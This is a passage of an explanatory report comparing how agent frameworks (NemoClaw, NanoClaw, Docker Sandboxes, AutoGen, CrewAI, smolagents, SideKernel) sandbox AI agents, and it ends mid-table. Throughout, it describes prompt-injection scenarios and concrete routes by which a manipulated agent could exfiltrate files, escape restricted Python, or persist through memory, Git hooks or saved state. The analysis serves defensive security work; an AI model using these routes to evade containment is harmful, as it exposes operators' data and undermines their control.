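NemoClaw and NanoClaw put the whole agent inside a sandbox before its first session, whereas Claude Code's optional sandbox covers only shell commands. NemoClaw, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is especially useful for comparing defaults because it can run OpenClaw inside its sandbox. The operator then gets much the same agent as in an ordinary OpenClaw installation, but with very different initial limits. NanoClaw is a smaller agent that its developers built around containers.

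NVIDIA (2026) released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March and labelled it alpha software that is "not production-ready". NemoClaw has since added support for other agents, including Hermes.

### OpenClaw inside OpenShell

NemoClaw installs NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox and configures it for the chosen agent. In May, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* described four layers of protection.

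| Layer | What it controls | What enforces it | Can it change while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Where the agent can connect | OpenShell's gateway | Yes |
| Filesystem | Which files the agent can read and write | Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, and the container's mounts | No, the operator must recreate the sandbox |
| Process | What the agent's programs can do | The container software | No, the operator must recreate the sandbox |
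| Inference | Which AI models the agent can use | OpenShell's gateway | Yes |

OpenClaw and OpenShell each have a separate program called a gateway. OpenClaw's receives chat messages and runs inside the sandbox with the agent, while OpenShell's stands between the sandbox and the outside world. By October, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* counted gateway authentication as a fifth layer. This layer determines which devices and programs may connect, and operators cannot change it while the sandbox runs.

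For the process layer, NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox runs AI agents as unprivileged processes* (2026) explains that OpenShell runs the agent as an ordinary user, rejects any policy that names the administrator account, and blocks dangerous requests to the kernel. The inference layer keeps the model provider's key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its requests through OpenShell, which adds the key before forwarding them.

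If a web page contains a planted instruction to upload private documents and the agent follows it, an ordinary OpenClaw installation runs the upload command on the host without an approval prompt. The model may be just as easy to fool in NemoClaw, but the command runs in a sandbox that doesn't contain the operator's documents unless the operator put them there. OpenShell also blocks the connection if the destination isn't on the permitted list.

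### What the agent can reach after onboarding

NVIDIA says NemoClaw denies network access by default, except to a baseline list of destinations. As of October, *Network Policies* lists an NVIDIA model service, OpenClaw's website, catalogue and documentation, the ClawHub skill collection, and the npm registry of JavaScript packages. The baseline does not include GitHub or any chat service.

Each entry also names the programs that may use it. OpenShell uses the kernel to identify the file a program started from, checks the programs that launched it, and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each file on first use. If the agent later replaces one of these files with its own program, the fingerprint no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection.

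The ClawHub entry is fairly loose because it lets both OpenClaw and Node, which runs JavaScript programs, fetch and send data. Since Node will run any script, an agent could presumably write one that sends data to ClawHub. Attackers have also uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, but a skill the agent installs in NemoClaw goes into the sandbox instead of onto the host.

The setup program then asks the operator to choose a policy tier, which adds destinations to the baseline.

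| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default |
| Balanced (the default) | Package registries, downloads from Hugging Face, and the chosen search service |
| Open | Everything in Balanced, plus chat services, Outlook, Jira, weather and other services |
| Personal | Nearly any address on ports 80 and 443, from any program in the sandbox |

An operator who accepts the default tier therefore gets more network access than the baseline allows. For Python packages, OpenShell permits only downloads. For npm, it checks the destination, port and program but not what the program sends, because inspecting that traffic would break the connection method that Node 22 uses. A manipulated agent might be able to publish stolen files on npm with an attacker's token. Cowork's filter had a similar weakness, which allowed uploads to an attacker's Anthropic account.

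The Personal tier removes most of the network protection. It lets the agent send data to nearly any server on the usual web ports without asking, and to private addresses, which could include other devices on the operator's home network. NVIDIA recommends the tier only for trusted prompts and data, which is hard to ensure when an agent browses the web. The tier's name could easily attract people who want a personal assistant. The other layers remain active. An operator who wants tighter network rules later has to create a new sandbox.

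### How an operator approves a new destination

The default tier doesn't include the weather services that NemoClaw offers as a separate preset. If the agent tries to download a forecast from an unlisted service, the following happens, according to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*:

1. OpenShell blocks the connection and adds it to a list of pending requests.
2. The operator opens a monitoring screen with `openshell term`. It shows the destination, the port and the program that made the request, and sometimes the web path.
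3. The operator presses `a` to approve the request or `x` to reject it. Pressing `A` approves all pending requests after a confirmation.
4. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the destination to the running policy.

This fails closed, since the destination stays blocked until somebody approves it. But an agent that works through a chat application may be waiting for an operator who isn't looking at that screen.

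An approval in NemoClaw survives restarts and lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox and creates a new one, although NVIDIA says it applies "for the current session". Rebuilding or cloning a sandbox carries over its current policy. An approval therefore works much like "always allow" in other frameworks.

Here the operator decides whether the agent should have continuing access to a destination, whereas a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode may concern only one command. This probably means fewer prompts, but an operator who approves a file-sharing site for one harmless download may have opened a route for a later upload.

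### What NVIDIA says can go wrong

For many settings, NVIDIA publishes the default, what the operator can change, and the risk of relaxing it. Three examples show how specific these warnings are.

| Setting | Default | Risk that NVIDIA gives for relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that may use a destination | Only the programs named in the entry | Any program in the sandbox can reach it, so the agent could send out data with `curl` or a Python script |
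| Permitted web methods | Varies; read-only for some destinations | Permitting `DELETE` on GitHub's interface lets the agent delete repositories |
| System folders | Read-only | The agent could replace programs such as `curl` with malicious versions |

NVIDIA also warns about one of its own defaults, which makes OpenClaw's configuration folder writable so the agent can install skills and manage its settings. According to *Understand Filesystem Controls*, from August, a manipulated agent could use this access to send its model requests to an attacker's server. OpenShell should still block that server if it isn't on the permitted list, but the Personal tier would let the traffic through.

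NVIDIA has described the folder inconsistently. In June, NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) described it as immutable, while the technical documentation from May and August describes it as writable by default. The documentation is more likely to be right because it gives the exact file permissions. By October, NVIDIA was telling operators not to treat the agent's configuration as an isolation boundary. That seems right, since the rules that confine the agent are outside the sandbox, where it cannot edit them.

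The filesystem layer can also fail open. Linux kernels older than version 5.13 don't support Landlock, and on those kernels NemoClaw skips its Landlock rules without a warning. The container's mounts still apply, but they give less precise control. This probably affects few people because Ubuntu has included Landlock since version 22.04.

Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA. In their case study of NemoClaw, OpenClaw and two other agents, Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. They concluded that operators need detailed knowledge and careful configuration to run these agents securely. In all four, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes outside input. These general findings support caution about NemoClaw, but they don't show how much safer it is than plain OpenClaw.

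*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) assesses NemoClaw's design without testing attacks against it. It finds that NemoClaw hardens the environment where commands run, but does not separate instructions from data or track where information goes between tool calls. A sandbox therefore limits the harm from a successful prompt injection but doesn't make one less likely.

### NanoClaw's container for each session

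NanoClaw appeared in February 2026. According to TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, brothers Lazer and Gavriel Cohen built it around a stripped-down version of Claude Code. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Gavriel Cohen (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent as potentially malicious and contain it, because a compromised agent can bypass approval prompts and lists of safe commands.

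He also kept the program small enough for one developer to read in an afternoon, at about 3,000 lines compared with roughly 400,000 for OpenClaw. A small program is easier to check, but this comparison understates the code NanoClaw needs, because Anthropic's Agent SDK does much of its work. An operator who reads all 3,000 lines still has to trust the SDK and the container software. Pirch and colleagues point out more generally that a small code base doesn't automatically provide strong isolation.

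NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed. Each active session runs in its own container as a user without special system privileges. The container can access the session's folder, a workspace that the agent's group shares, and some read-only program code, but not the operator's home folder or SSH keys. The agent can read its container settings but cannot change them.

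An operator can give the agent access to more folders, but only if a separate allowlist file on the host permits them. If that file doesn't exist, NanoClaw adds no folders. It also refuses paths that match built-in patterns for sensitive files, such as `.ssh` and `.env`, and the operator cannot remove those patterns.

The host still has to exchange files with the container, which creates another risk. When someone sends an attachment, the host writes it into an inbox folder that the agent can also change. A compromised agent could replace that folder with a symbolic link to another place on the host, causing the host to write the file there. NanoClaw therefore checks that the folders are real folders, not links, and that the final path stays inside the session's folder before it writes the file.

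API keys stay in a vault on the host. The vault adds them to outgoing web requests, so the agent can use a key without reading it. If the vault is unavailable, NanoClaw does not start the container.

Network access is much more open. NanoClaw's default settings direct programs to send their traffic through the vault, but they don't stop a program from connecting directly to any server. A stricter mode, egress lockdown, makes the vault the only route out. It is off by default because it breaks tools that cannot use the vault's proxy. Documents that a NanoClaw agent can see are therefore easier to steal than those in a NemoClaw sandbox on the default tier, even though both agents start in a container.

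### What a microVM adds to a container

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a malicious program escape. Cohen's February claim that an agent cannot escape NanoClaw's container "regardless of configuration" is therefore too strong.

In March, Docker (2026) announced that NanoClaw could run in Docker Sandboxes, which use microVMs. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host. NanoClaw's security documentation describes ordinary containers, so the microVM appears to be opt-in.

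It isn't entirely clear how far this also separates NanoClaw's agents from one another. Docker describes one microVM for each agent, but TechTarget describes NanoClaw's container system running inside a microVM. If several agents share a microVM, an agent that escapes its container might reach the others without reaching the host.

Docker's president, Mark Cavage, told TechTarget that "agents break the container model". He argued that developers normally build a container once and leave it unchanged while it runs, whereas an agent immediately tries to install packages, modify files and start databases. This is a reason to give agents an environment they can change more freely, but it doesn't show that containers can't handle them. NanoClaw already lets an agent in a container request new packages, which an administrator must approve.

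Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) makes a stronger argument for microVMs when coding agents need to run Docker themselves. Running Docker inside a container requires elevated privileges, which weaken the isolation. Giving the agent access to the host's Docker instead lets it control much of the host. A microVM avoids both problems because it contains a separate copy of Docker. The agent can have administrator rights inside the microVM because the security boundary is the microVM itself, not the agent's user account.

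Docker also claims that "There is no tradeoff", but its sandboxes cannot share the container images they download, so each keeps its own copy. A Docker Captain, one of the company's recognised community experts, calls this wasteful but worthwhile on Docker's own site.

Part of the isolation boundary is new, which is also a reason for some caution about the security claim. Docker prefers microVMs to some lighter kinds of isolation partly because mature hypervisors have fewer security bugs. Its sandboxes use each system's established hypervisor, but Docker wrote its own virtual machine software to run them on macOS, Windows and Linux, and that software doesn't yet have the record that Docker's comparison relies on.

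### What isolation leaves open

As of November, the ordinary `sbx run` command gives the agent write access to the current folder on the host, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The agent can delete the project or leave something harmful for the developer to run later. The project folder is therefore an exception to the claim in Docker's announcement that an agent could work without approval prompts "while your host machine remains untouched".

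For example, the agent can add a Git hook, a script that runs when a developer commits or pushes code. Git hooks don't appear in the usual list of changes, so a developer who checks only that list could miss the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Docker tells users to review an agent's changes as they would a contribution from a stranger.

Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent works on a private copy and the original project is read-only. The agent can still read everything in the project, including passwords in `.env` files, because a microVM doesn't protect secrets that the operator has placed inside it.

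Credentials are safer outside the sandbox, but the agent can still misuse them. Docker forwards the host's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, so any program inside can use the private key to log in or sign data, even though the key itself never enters. NanoClaw's vault has the same limit. A manipulated agent cannot copy a key but can make any request that the key permits. Operators can require approval for each use, but this adds more prompts.

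Permitted services are probably the hardest problem for a personal assistant. The consultancy Thoughtworks argued in February 2026 that no sandbox removes the trade-off, because operators choose what an agent can access and therefore what they could lose. It used Willison's "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. An email account has all three, because a stranger can send an instruction, the inbox contains private messages, and the agent can forward them. The sandbox doesn't block this when it happens through a mail service the operator deliberately connected.

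The same applies to mistakes, because an agent with permission to delete mail can do so from inside a microVM.

NanoClaw's developers acknowledge these limits. They say a compromised agent can still post an attacker's messages to permitted chats, destroy its workspace, spend money through its credentials and write harmful instructions into its own memory. The last of these contradicts Cohen's claim in February that nothing an agent does can persist after its container is gone, because the memory folder remains and influences later sessions. The developers advise operators to keep an agent that talks to strangers separate from one that has access to code or valuable accounts.

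Thoughtworks recommends monitoring highly privileged agents and intervening when they behave unexpectedly, but it considered the tools for this immature in February. It advised keeping agents away from sensitive data and high-stakes work.

### What users lose, and how they get it back

People often want an agent like OpenClaw because it can use the programs already on their computer. A sandbox removes much of that access. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* says a sandboxed agent cannot reach host programs, the host's own containers, or files outside the project. It suggests starting with a network policy that blocks unlisted destinations, then widening access deliberately.

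Each project restores access differently.

| What the user loses | NemoClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Local files and applications | A writable workspace in the sandbox, and a preset for AI models running on the host | Extra folders from the host, if the allowlist permits them |
| Outside services | Presets for services such as GitHub, Slack and Outlook, or approval of individual destinations | Open internet access by default; the vault supplies credentials |
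| Easy installation of tools | Package registries in the default tier | Approval cards for new packages and tool servers |

Neither approach fully restores the agent's access to local applications. NemoClaw's Outlook preset, for example, lets the agent reach Microsoft's mail service but doesn't let it operate the Outlook program on the user's desktop. The preset also brings back the risks of giving an agent access to email.

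Setting up the framework also takes work. NVIDIA provides a guided setup program for NemoClaw that checks credentials, connects chat services and creates the sandbox. NanoClaw keeps its core small by leaving out most integrations. To add one, the operator has a coding agent merge the code into their copy, and is supposed to review the code first. This gives developers close control, but people who can't read code have to trust the coding agent's work.

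Cohen doubts that businesses will choose the most secure product. He told TechTarget that they will choose an agent they can understand, deploy easily and get value from quickly.

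## AutoGen, CrewAI and smolagents: what happens when no sandbox is available

AutoGen, CrewAI and smolagents are Python libraries for building agents. A developer who builds a weather assistant with one of them inherits the library's default for running code the model writes, and so does everyone who installs the assistant. All three libraries have supported Docker, the container software, but it is a separate program that many computers don't have.

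When Docker is missing, a library can stop with an error, run the code on the host, or switch to a weaker restriction that needs no extra software. AutoGen stopped with an error in 2024, but a later rewrite runs the code on the host. CrewAI switched to a weaker restriction until it removed its code tool in spring 2026. smolagents uses a weaker restriction by default, even when Docker is installed.

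### AutoGen's error in 2024

AutoGen is Microsoft's library for building groups of agents that exchange messages. In its early versions, one agent typically wrote code and another, the `UserProxyAgent`, ran it. According to Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024), the `UserProxyAgent` could run code by default, in the same environment as AutoGen itself. That environment was the host unless the developer had put AutoGen in a container. Microsoft thought new users could easily overlook the risk.

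In January 2024, AutoGen 0.2.8 changed the default of `use_docker` to `True`. With this default, AutoGen started a container for each round of code and shut it down afterwards. If AutoGen was already inside a container, it ran the code there. If Docker wasn't running, AutoGen raised an error.

Programs that had worked on computers without Docker now failed, and the release notes, as copied in NewReleases' *pypi pyautogen 0.2.8*, list the new default as a breaking change. The notes for the previous version had warned developers about it, according to NewReleases. Developers could avoid the error without installing Docker in any of these ways:

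- setting `code_execution_config=False`, which stops an agent from running code at all
- setting `use_docker` to `False` for one agent, which runs its code on the host
- setting the environment variable `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to `False`, which does the same for every agent

Microsoft deliberately made opting out easy. It accepted that people trying AutoGen for the first time might not care about isolation, but wanted them to know that code would run on their own machine. They learn this from the error, but a developer who just wants an example to work can change a setting much faster than they can install Docker. The environment variable is easier for a colleague to miss than an explicit `use_docker=False`, because it is part of the computer's settings rather than the program.

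Two versions later, Microsoft also turned off code execution by default in `ConversableAgent`, AutoGen's general-purpose agent, according to NewReleases. After that, Docker mattered for this agent only if developers turned code execution on.

### AutoGen's rewrite runs the code on the host

Microsoft later rewrote AutoGen. As of January 2026, the rewrite includes a function, `create_default_code_executor`, that picks where code runs for developers who don't want to choose. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors*, the function uses Docker if it responds. Otherwise, it issues a warning that recommends Docker and returns an executor that runs code on the host.

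The function also falls back to the host if Docker responds but AutoGen's Docker executor fails to initialize. In that case, it discards the original error and warns that Docker is "not available or not running", which could lead a developer to investigate the wrong problem.

Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* documents this order of preference, so developers can learn about it in advance. They can avoid it by specifying the Docker executor directly instead of calling the function.

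Magentic-One, a ready-made team of agents in AutoGen, has the same fallback. Its agents browse the web, read local files, and write and run code. Magentic-One uses the Docker executor only if Docker is available, although a comment in an example in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, as of February 2026, describes it as the default. Code also runs without approval unless the developer supplies an approval function.

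In the same file, Microsoft warns that web pages may be able to manipulate Magentic-One through prompt injection, and tells developers to run all tasks in containers. But on a computer without Docker, Magentic-One runs tasks outside a container by default.

Magentic-One's original default of running code locally seems to have been partly an accident. According to a commit message in AutoGen's *magentic-one-cli* (2025), the developers had presumably copied the code from a benchmarking tool that already ran inside Docker. Local execution was reasonable there, but outside a container the same line of code ran programs directly on the host. The commit made Docker the default for Magentic-One's command-line program. It kept local execution as the library's default so that existing programs would continue to work, but deprecated that behaviour immediately.

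By February 2026 the library preferred Docker and warned developers to specify an executor if they hadn't. This is a good direction, because requiring an explicit choice removes the need to guess whether a developer would accept host execution.

### CrewAI's fallback to restricted Python

CrewAI is another library for building teams of agents. Its Code Interpreter tool let an agent run Python code if the developer added the tool or set `allow_code_execution=True`. According to CrewAI's *Code Interpreter*, the tool normally used a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, it ran the code in a restricted Python environment that blocked many modules and built-in functions. The developer could also turn on an "unsafe" mode, off by default, that ran code directly on the host.

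Unlike a container, a restricted Python environment is enforced by other Python code, which must block every route from the language to the rest of the computer. CrewAI's environment relied on a list of blocked modules. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about lists of prohibitions applied here too, because the list omitted a module through which code could escape.

The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), a security note first published on 30 March, describes this omission and three other flaws, all reported by Yarden Porat of Cyata. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent run harmful code, and might then reach the host if Docker was unavailable.

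Another flaw, according to the CERT Coordination Center, was that CrewAI didn't properly check that Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked before each execution. Either way, if Docker stopped halfway through a job, the next piece of code could run with weaker protection, even if the developer had confirmed at the start that Docker was running.

CrewAI first responded that it had documented the fallback, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. But it conceded that users might expect Docker isolation throughout, and called the fallback "silent". The tool did print its chosen method to standard output, which people using a finished application may never see. CrewAI said it was considering clearer warnings and an option to fail closed.

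CrewAI eventually removed the tool in version 1.14.0 and deprecated the settings for running code. It had made both changes by 9 April, when the next version came out, according to CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026). In a statement dated 20 May, the company said current releases fixed all four flaws. The main text of the security note still says that no complete patch is available, probably because that part wasn't updated.

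CrewAI now directs developers to outside sandbox services, and on 25 April it added tools for two of them, E2B and Daytona. This removes the silent fallback from new versions, but old versions still have it. Developers who use these services need an account with the provider and have to send it the code they want to run. As of version 1.15.8, CrewAI marks an E2B key as required for the E2B tools.

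### smolagents and its local Python executor

smolagents, from the AI company Hugging Face, has agents that write their actions as Python code. In a 2025 tutorial, Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the company states that this code runs in the user's own environment by default. The quick-start example given by Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, still creates an agent without choosing a sandbox, although he tells developers to use one. Installing Docker isn't enough to change this. In the 2025 version, the developer also had to set `executor_type="docker"`.

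The default executor, `LocalPythonExecutor`, doesn't pass the model's code to the ordinary Python interpreter. It breaks the code down into individual operations and carries them out one at a time under its own rules:

- It refuses to import any module outside a short list, which includes `math` and `datetime`, unless the developer permits more.
- It refuses any operation that Hugging Face hasn't explicitly defined.
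- It stops a loop after a million repetitions.

This is stricter than CrewAI's approach because it starts from what the code is allowed to do. It should catch many ordinary mistakes. For example, a script that tries to import Python's `os` module to delete a folder fails at the import.

The rules can still have gaps, because a permitted part of Python may give access to a forbidden one. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in smolagents 1.14.0 that let attackers bypass the restrictions and run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0, according to GitLab.

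Code can also do harm with a package the developer has permitted. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, an image library that a program could use to fill the disk with thousands of pictures. If a developer permits a general web package so that the agent can download a forecast, the agent can probably also upload data with it.

The tutorial plays down the danger of a deliberate attack. It argues that malicious code would require a model that had been tampered with, but elsewhere it lists prompt injection as another source of harmful code.

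Hugging Face's later warnings are clearer. When it tightened the local executor in version 1.21.0, it said the executor was "not fully isolated" and told developers to run untrusted code elsewhere. As of June 2026, its *Python code executors* states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox", and Roucher writes that attackers can bypass it.

Developers who want real isolation can use cloud sandboxes from E2B, Blaxel or Modal, or run a Docker container themselves. Roucher also lists a lightweight option based on WebAssembly, a format for running code inside browsers and similar environments. In the simplest E2B setup, smolagents calls the model from the developer's computer. It sends the agent's state to the sandbox at the start of each run, then sends the generated code and gets back only the output. In 2025 this didn't work for agents that manage other agents, because the sandbox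 had no credentials for calling a model. The suggested solution was to move all the agents into the sandbox along with an access token, which harmful code could then steal.

Results returned from the sandbox can also put the host at risk. Python's pickle format can carry almost any object, but loading it can also run code, so an attacker could use it to get from the sandbox to the host. By default, Hugging Face's smolagents accepts only JSON, a plain data format, and raises an error if a result can't be converted to it. An optional older mode tries JSON first and falls back to pickle with a warning.

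The reference entry for smolagents' Docker executor doesn't cover what happens when a developer selects Docker but Docker isn't running, so the behavior there is less clear. The introduction in Hugging Face's *smolagents* advertises support for Docker and three cloud services "to make it secure", but that sentence doesn't mention that code runs locally by default.

### The same program on a computer without Docker

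Suppose a developer builds the weather assistant on a laptop with Docker, then gives it to a colleague whose computer doesn't have Docker. The developer hasn't specified where code runs, so that depends on the library.

| Library | What happens on the colleague's computer | What shows the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2.8 (2024) | The code does not run | An error |
| AutoGen's rewrite, with the default function (January 2026) | The code runs on the host | A warning |
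| CrewAI's Code Interpreter (removed by April 2026) | The code runs in restricted Python | A line in the program's output |
| smolagents, with the local executor | The code runs in restricted Python, as it did on the laptop | There is no difference |

AutoGen's old behaviour is the most annoying for the colleague, who has to install Docker or ask the developer for help, but it keeps both of them from thinking the program is protected when it isn't. With AutoGen's default function, the assistant works on both computers, and a developer who tests it only on the laptop may never see the warning.

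Restricted Python is better than unrestricted host execution because it offers some protection against mistakes, but people may rely on it as if it were a container. CrewAI made this more likely by calling its restricted environment a "sandbox". Because the smolagents default doesn't depend on Docker, developers can test the same protection their colleagues will get.

Raising an error seems the best default when a developer has chosen a sandbox or been told that the library provides one. An error causes little disruption if it appears before any code has run. It can cause more if Docker fails in the middle of a long job, since earlier steps may already have changed files or sent messages, but running the remaining steps without the expected protection could make things worse. OpenClaw follows a similar rule when an operator requests a sandbox, but it runs commands on the host if nobody has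 requested one.

Every row of the table could accurately be labelled "supports Docker", so a developer can't learn from that label what will happen on a computer without Docker. A developer can find out by turning Docker off and having the agent run some harmless code. The test is worth repeating with Docker running at the start and stopped halfway through, because CrewAI's tool could lose its container at that point and continue.

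## SideKernel: why many developers run no sandbox

A developer can have a working sandbox available and still run a coding agent directly on the host. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) reports that fewer than 40% of the agent users he surveyed ran their agents in a sandbox. He then built SideKernel, a macOS sandbox based on their answers, as a practicum project at Georgia Tech. It runs Claude Code inside a microVM.

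### Who answered the survey

Prasakis recruited 80 people through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. Of these, 68 used coding agents. A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, and 59 used Claude Code.

Prasakis asked the 68 respondents whether they had used an isolation environment for coding agents. Twenty-six (38.2%) currently used one, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share of current users could plausibly be from about 28% to 50%. Prasakis treats the results as informal signals. He thinks real adoption is probably much lower, because security specialists are overrepresented in the sample.

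However, the question may also have missed some sandboxes. Twenty-six of the respondents used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default. Yet the tools that current users commonly named were all separate from the agent: Docker Sandboxes, full virtual machines, a product called nono, and dedicated computers. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used an isolation environment also said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Some of them may not have had one on, since Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If all seven did, the share of respondents without any sandbox falls from 62% to 51%.

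The survey therefore supports the narrower claim that most of these developers had not added a separate sandbox to their agent. It is weak evidence about how many run no sandbox at all, because one of the two errors raises that estimate and the other lowers it.

Usage data from the code editor Cursor doesn't depend on what people count as a sandbox. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with Cursor's sandbox in February. But this figure counts requests, so it doesn't show what share of people used the sandbox.

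### Why people had never used one

The 35 people who had never used an isolation environment could choose several reasons.

| Reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is sufficient | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

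Only four developers had looked at sandboxes and found them too difficult. Prasakis designed SideKernel to be easier to use than other sandboxes, but ease of use cannot help people who never consider installing one. It may matter more for keeping users, since six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Some developers may see little benefit in a sandbox because they already supervise their agents. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% of technologists said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

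Experienced developers disagree about whether an agent needs a sandbox. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines what four prominent practitioners have written about their work. One of them, Willison, considers a sandbox the only credible defence, while another, Steinberger, gives his coding agent access to his whole projects folder and doesn't discuss any further limits.

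### How a SideKernel session works

Prasakis wanted a session to feel much like running Claude Code directly on a Mac. It works as follows:

1. The developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder. The program starts a new Linux microVM and makes the folder available inside it. Changes made on either side appear on the other.
2. Claude Code runs inside the microVM, where it comes preinstalled. SideKernel copies the developer's existing skills, plugins and agents from the Mac before startup.
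3. When Claude Code contacts Anthropic's model, a small proxy on the Mac adds the login credentials. The credentials normally stay in the Mac's password store, the Keychain, and the developer has to approve SideKernel's access to them. If the developer first logs in from inside the microVM, SideKernel moves the credentials to the Keychain and deletes the copy inside.
4. If Claude needs a file from outside the project, it requests the file with a command called `sk-drop`. The developer approves the request in a window on the Mac.
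5. If the project starts a local web server, SideKernel detects the open port and makes it available on the Mac.
6. The developer can type `save` to keep installed packages and settings for later sessions.

Developers can copy text in both directions and paste screenshots into Claude. People who work with an agent all day will use these small conveniences often.

SideKernel appears to leave outbound network access open until someone turns on its kill switch. The switch blocks everything except Anthropic's model service, and turning it off requires the developer's approval. SideKernel can't yet allow a chosen list of other destinations, so a developer who has turned on the switch must reopen the whole network to download one package.

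Prasakis accepts some of these risks to make the sandbox easier to use. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a sandbox for agents must restrict outbound network access, block writes outside the workspace, and block writes to configuration files wherever they are. Of these three protections, SideKernel's defaults provide only the block on writes outside the workspace. So a manipulated agent can send the project's files to an attacker, or change configuration files or Git hooks in the project folder, which may then run on the Mac.

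The `save` command could also let an attack persist into later sessions. It runs inside the microVM, and Prasakis describes no approval step for it, so a manipulated agent might save a malicious program that is still there when the developer opens another project. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

### What still works inside the sandbox

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other products that run coding agents in microVMs on a Mac. He wrote 23 tests based on the three most common kinds of difficulty in his survey: sharing files, networking, and setting up the environment. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

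| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

These totals are weak evidence of which product is best, because the test for pasting an image counts as much as the test for restricting network access. Prasakis also wrote the tests, ran them and developed one of the products. He acknowledges this bias and tried to limit it by fixing the criteria in advance, but he didn't apply them consistently. To pass one test, a product must let the developer bring in an outside file without running a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all need such a command, yet he passed all three, an error that in this case favoured his competitors.

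All five products kept installed packages after a restart and could handle a 10-gigabyte file. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM can open a port to the host only if the developer requests it before the sandbox starts, so a developer who finds they need one mid-session has to restart.

None of the five sandboxes notified the programs inside them when a file changed on the Mac. Many development tools depend on these notifications to rebuild a program or reload a web page when the developer saves a file. Inside these sandboxes, they may keep showing the old version until someone restarts the tools.

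A Linux microVM also can't run everything a Mac can. Prasakis says SideKernel is unsuitable for testing native macOS applications built with SwiftUI, Apple's interface toolkit, and that it lacks some Mac terminal commands. The tests don't show how many real projects would build and run without changes. Prasakis also meant to test a sixth product, VibeBox, but followed its instructions on two Macs and couldn't get it working on either.

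### Startup time and memory

Prasakis did not measure SideKernel's startup time, memory use or effect on running speed. In his survey, four of the 33 current and former sandbox users said the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. That figure excludes anyone who gave up on the idea before trying a sandbox.

Cursor's developers took performance more seriously. They rejected virtual machines on macOS because of "unacceptable startup latency and memory overhead", though Haugland gives no timings. They chose Seatbelt instead, which doesn't need a second operating system.

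Lighter sandboxes can be slow too. On Linux, Cursor has to find every file the developer wants to hide from the agent and replace it with a locked copy, which is the slowest part of the process. In *Documentation feedback*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user with tens of thousands of files in a repository reports that some patterns in the list of hidden files made even `whoami` slow to start in the sandbox. This is one person's experience, but it shows that the delay can depend more on the project than on the command.

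How much startup time matters also depends on how often a sandbox starts. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lightweight Linux sandbox, argues that setting up a container or microVM can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. SideKernel starts one microVM for a whole session, so the developer waits only once, but the microVM takes up memory until the session ends.

Studies of server sandboxes suggest that developers could start sandboxes faster and run more of them on one machine. *Readie* (2026) presents a system that starts sandboxes from a small set of saved memory states. The system prepared them 6.3 times faster than a single large image did, and three times faster than saving a separate state for each request, with the same storage budget. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains agents. About 90% of them used,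 on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, so a server can run many at once. Memory was harder to share because microVMs often have more than their programs need and rarely release the inactive part.

These measurements come from servers running many sandboxes, and the tasks differ from a developer's work on a laptop, so they can't show how much longer a test suite would take in SideKernel. A direct comparison would use one machine to run the same projects on the host, under Seatbelt and in a microVM. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether Cursor's developers were right to rule out virtual machines.

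### Setup, broken tools and debugging

The people who had used a sandbox complained more about their own time than about the computer's performance. Prasakis let them choose several difficulties.

| Difficulty | Number of 33 current and former users |
|---|---|
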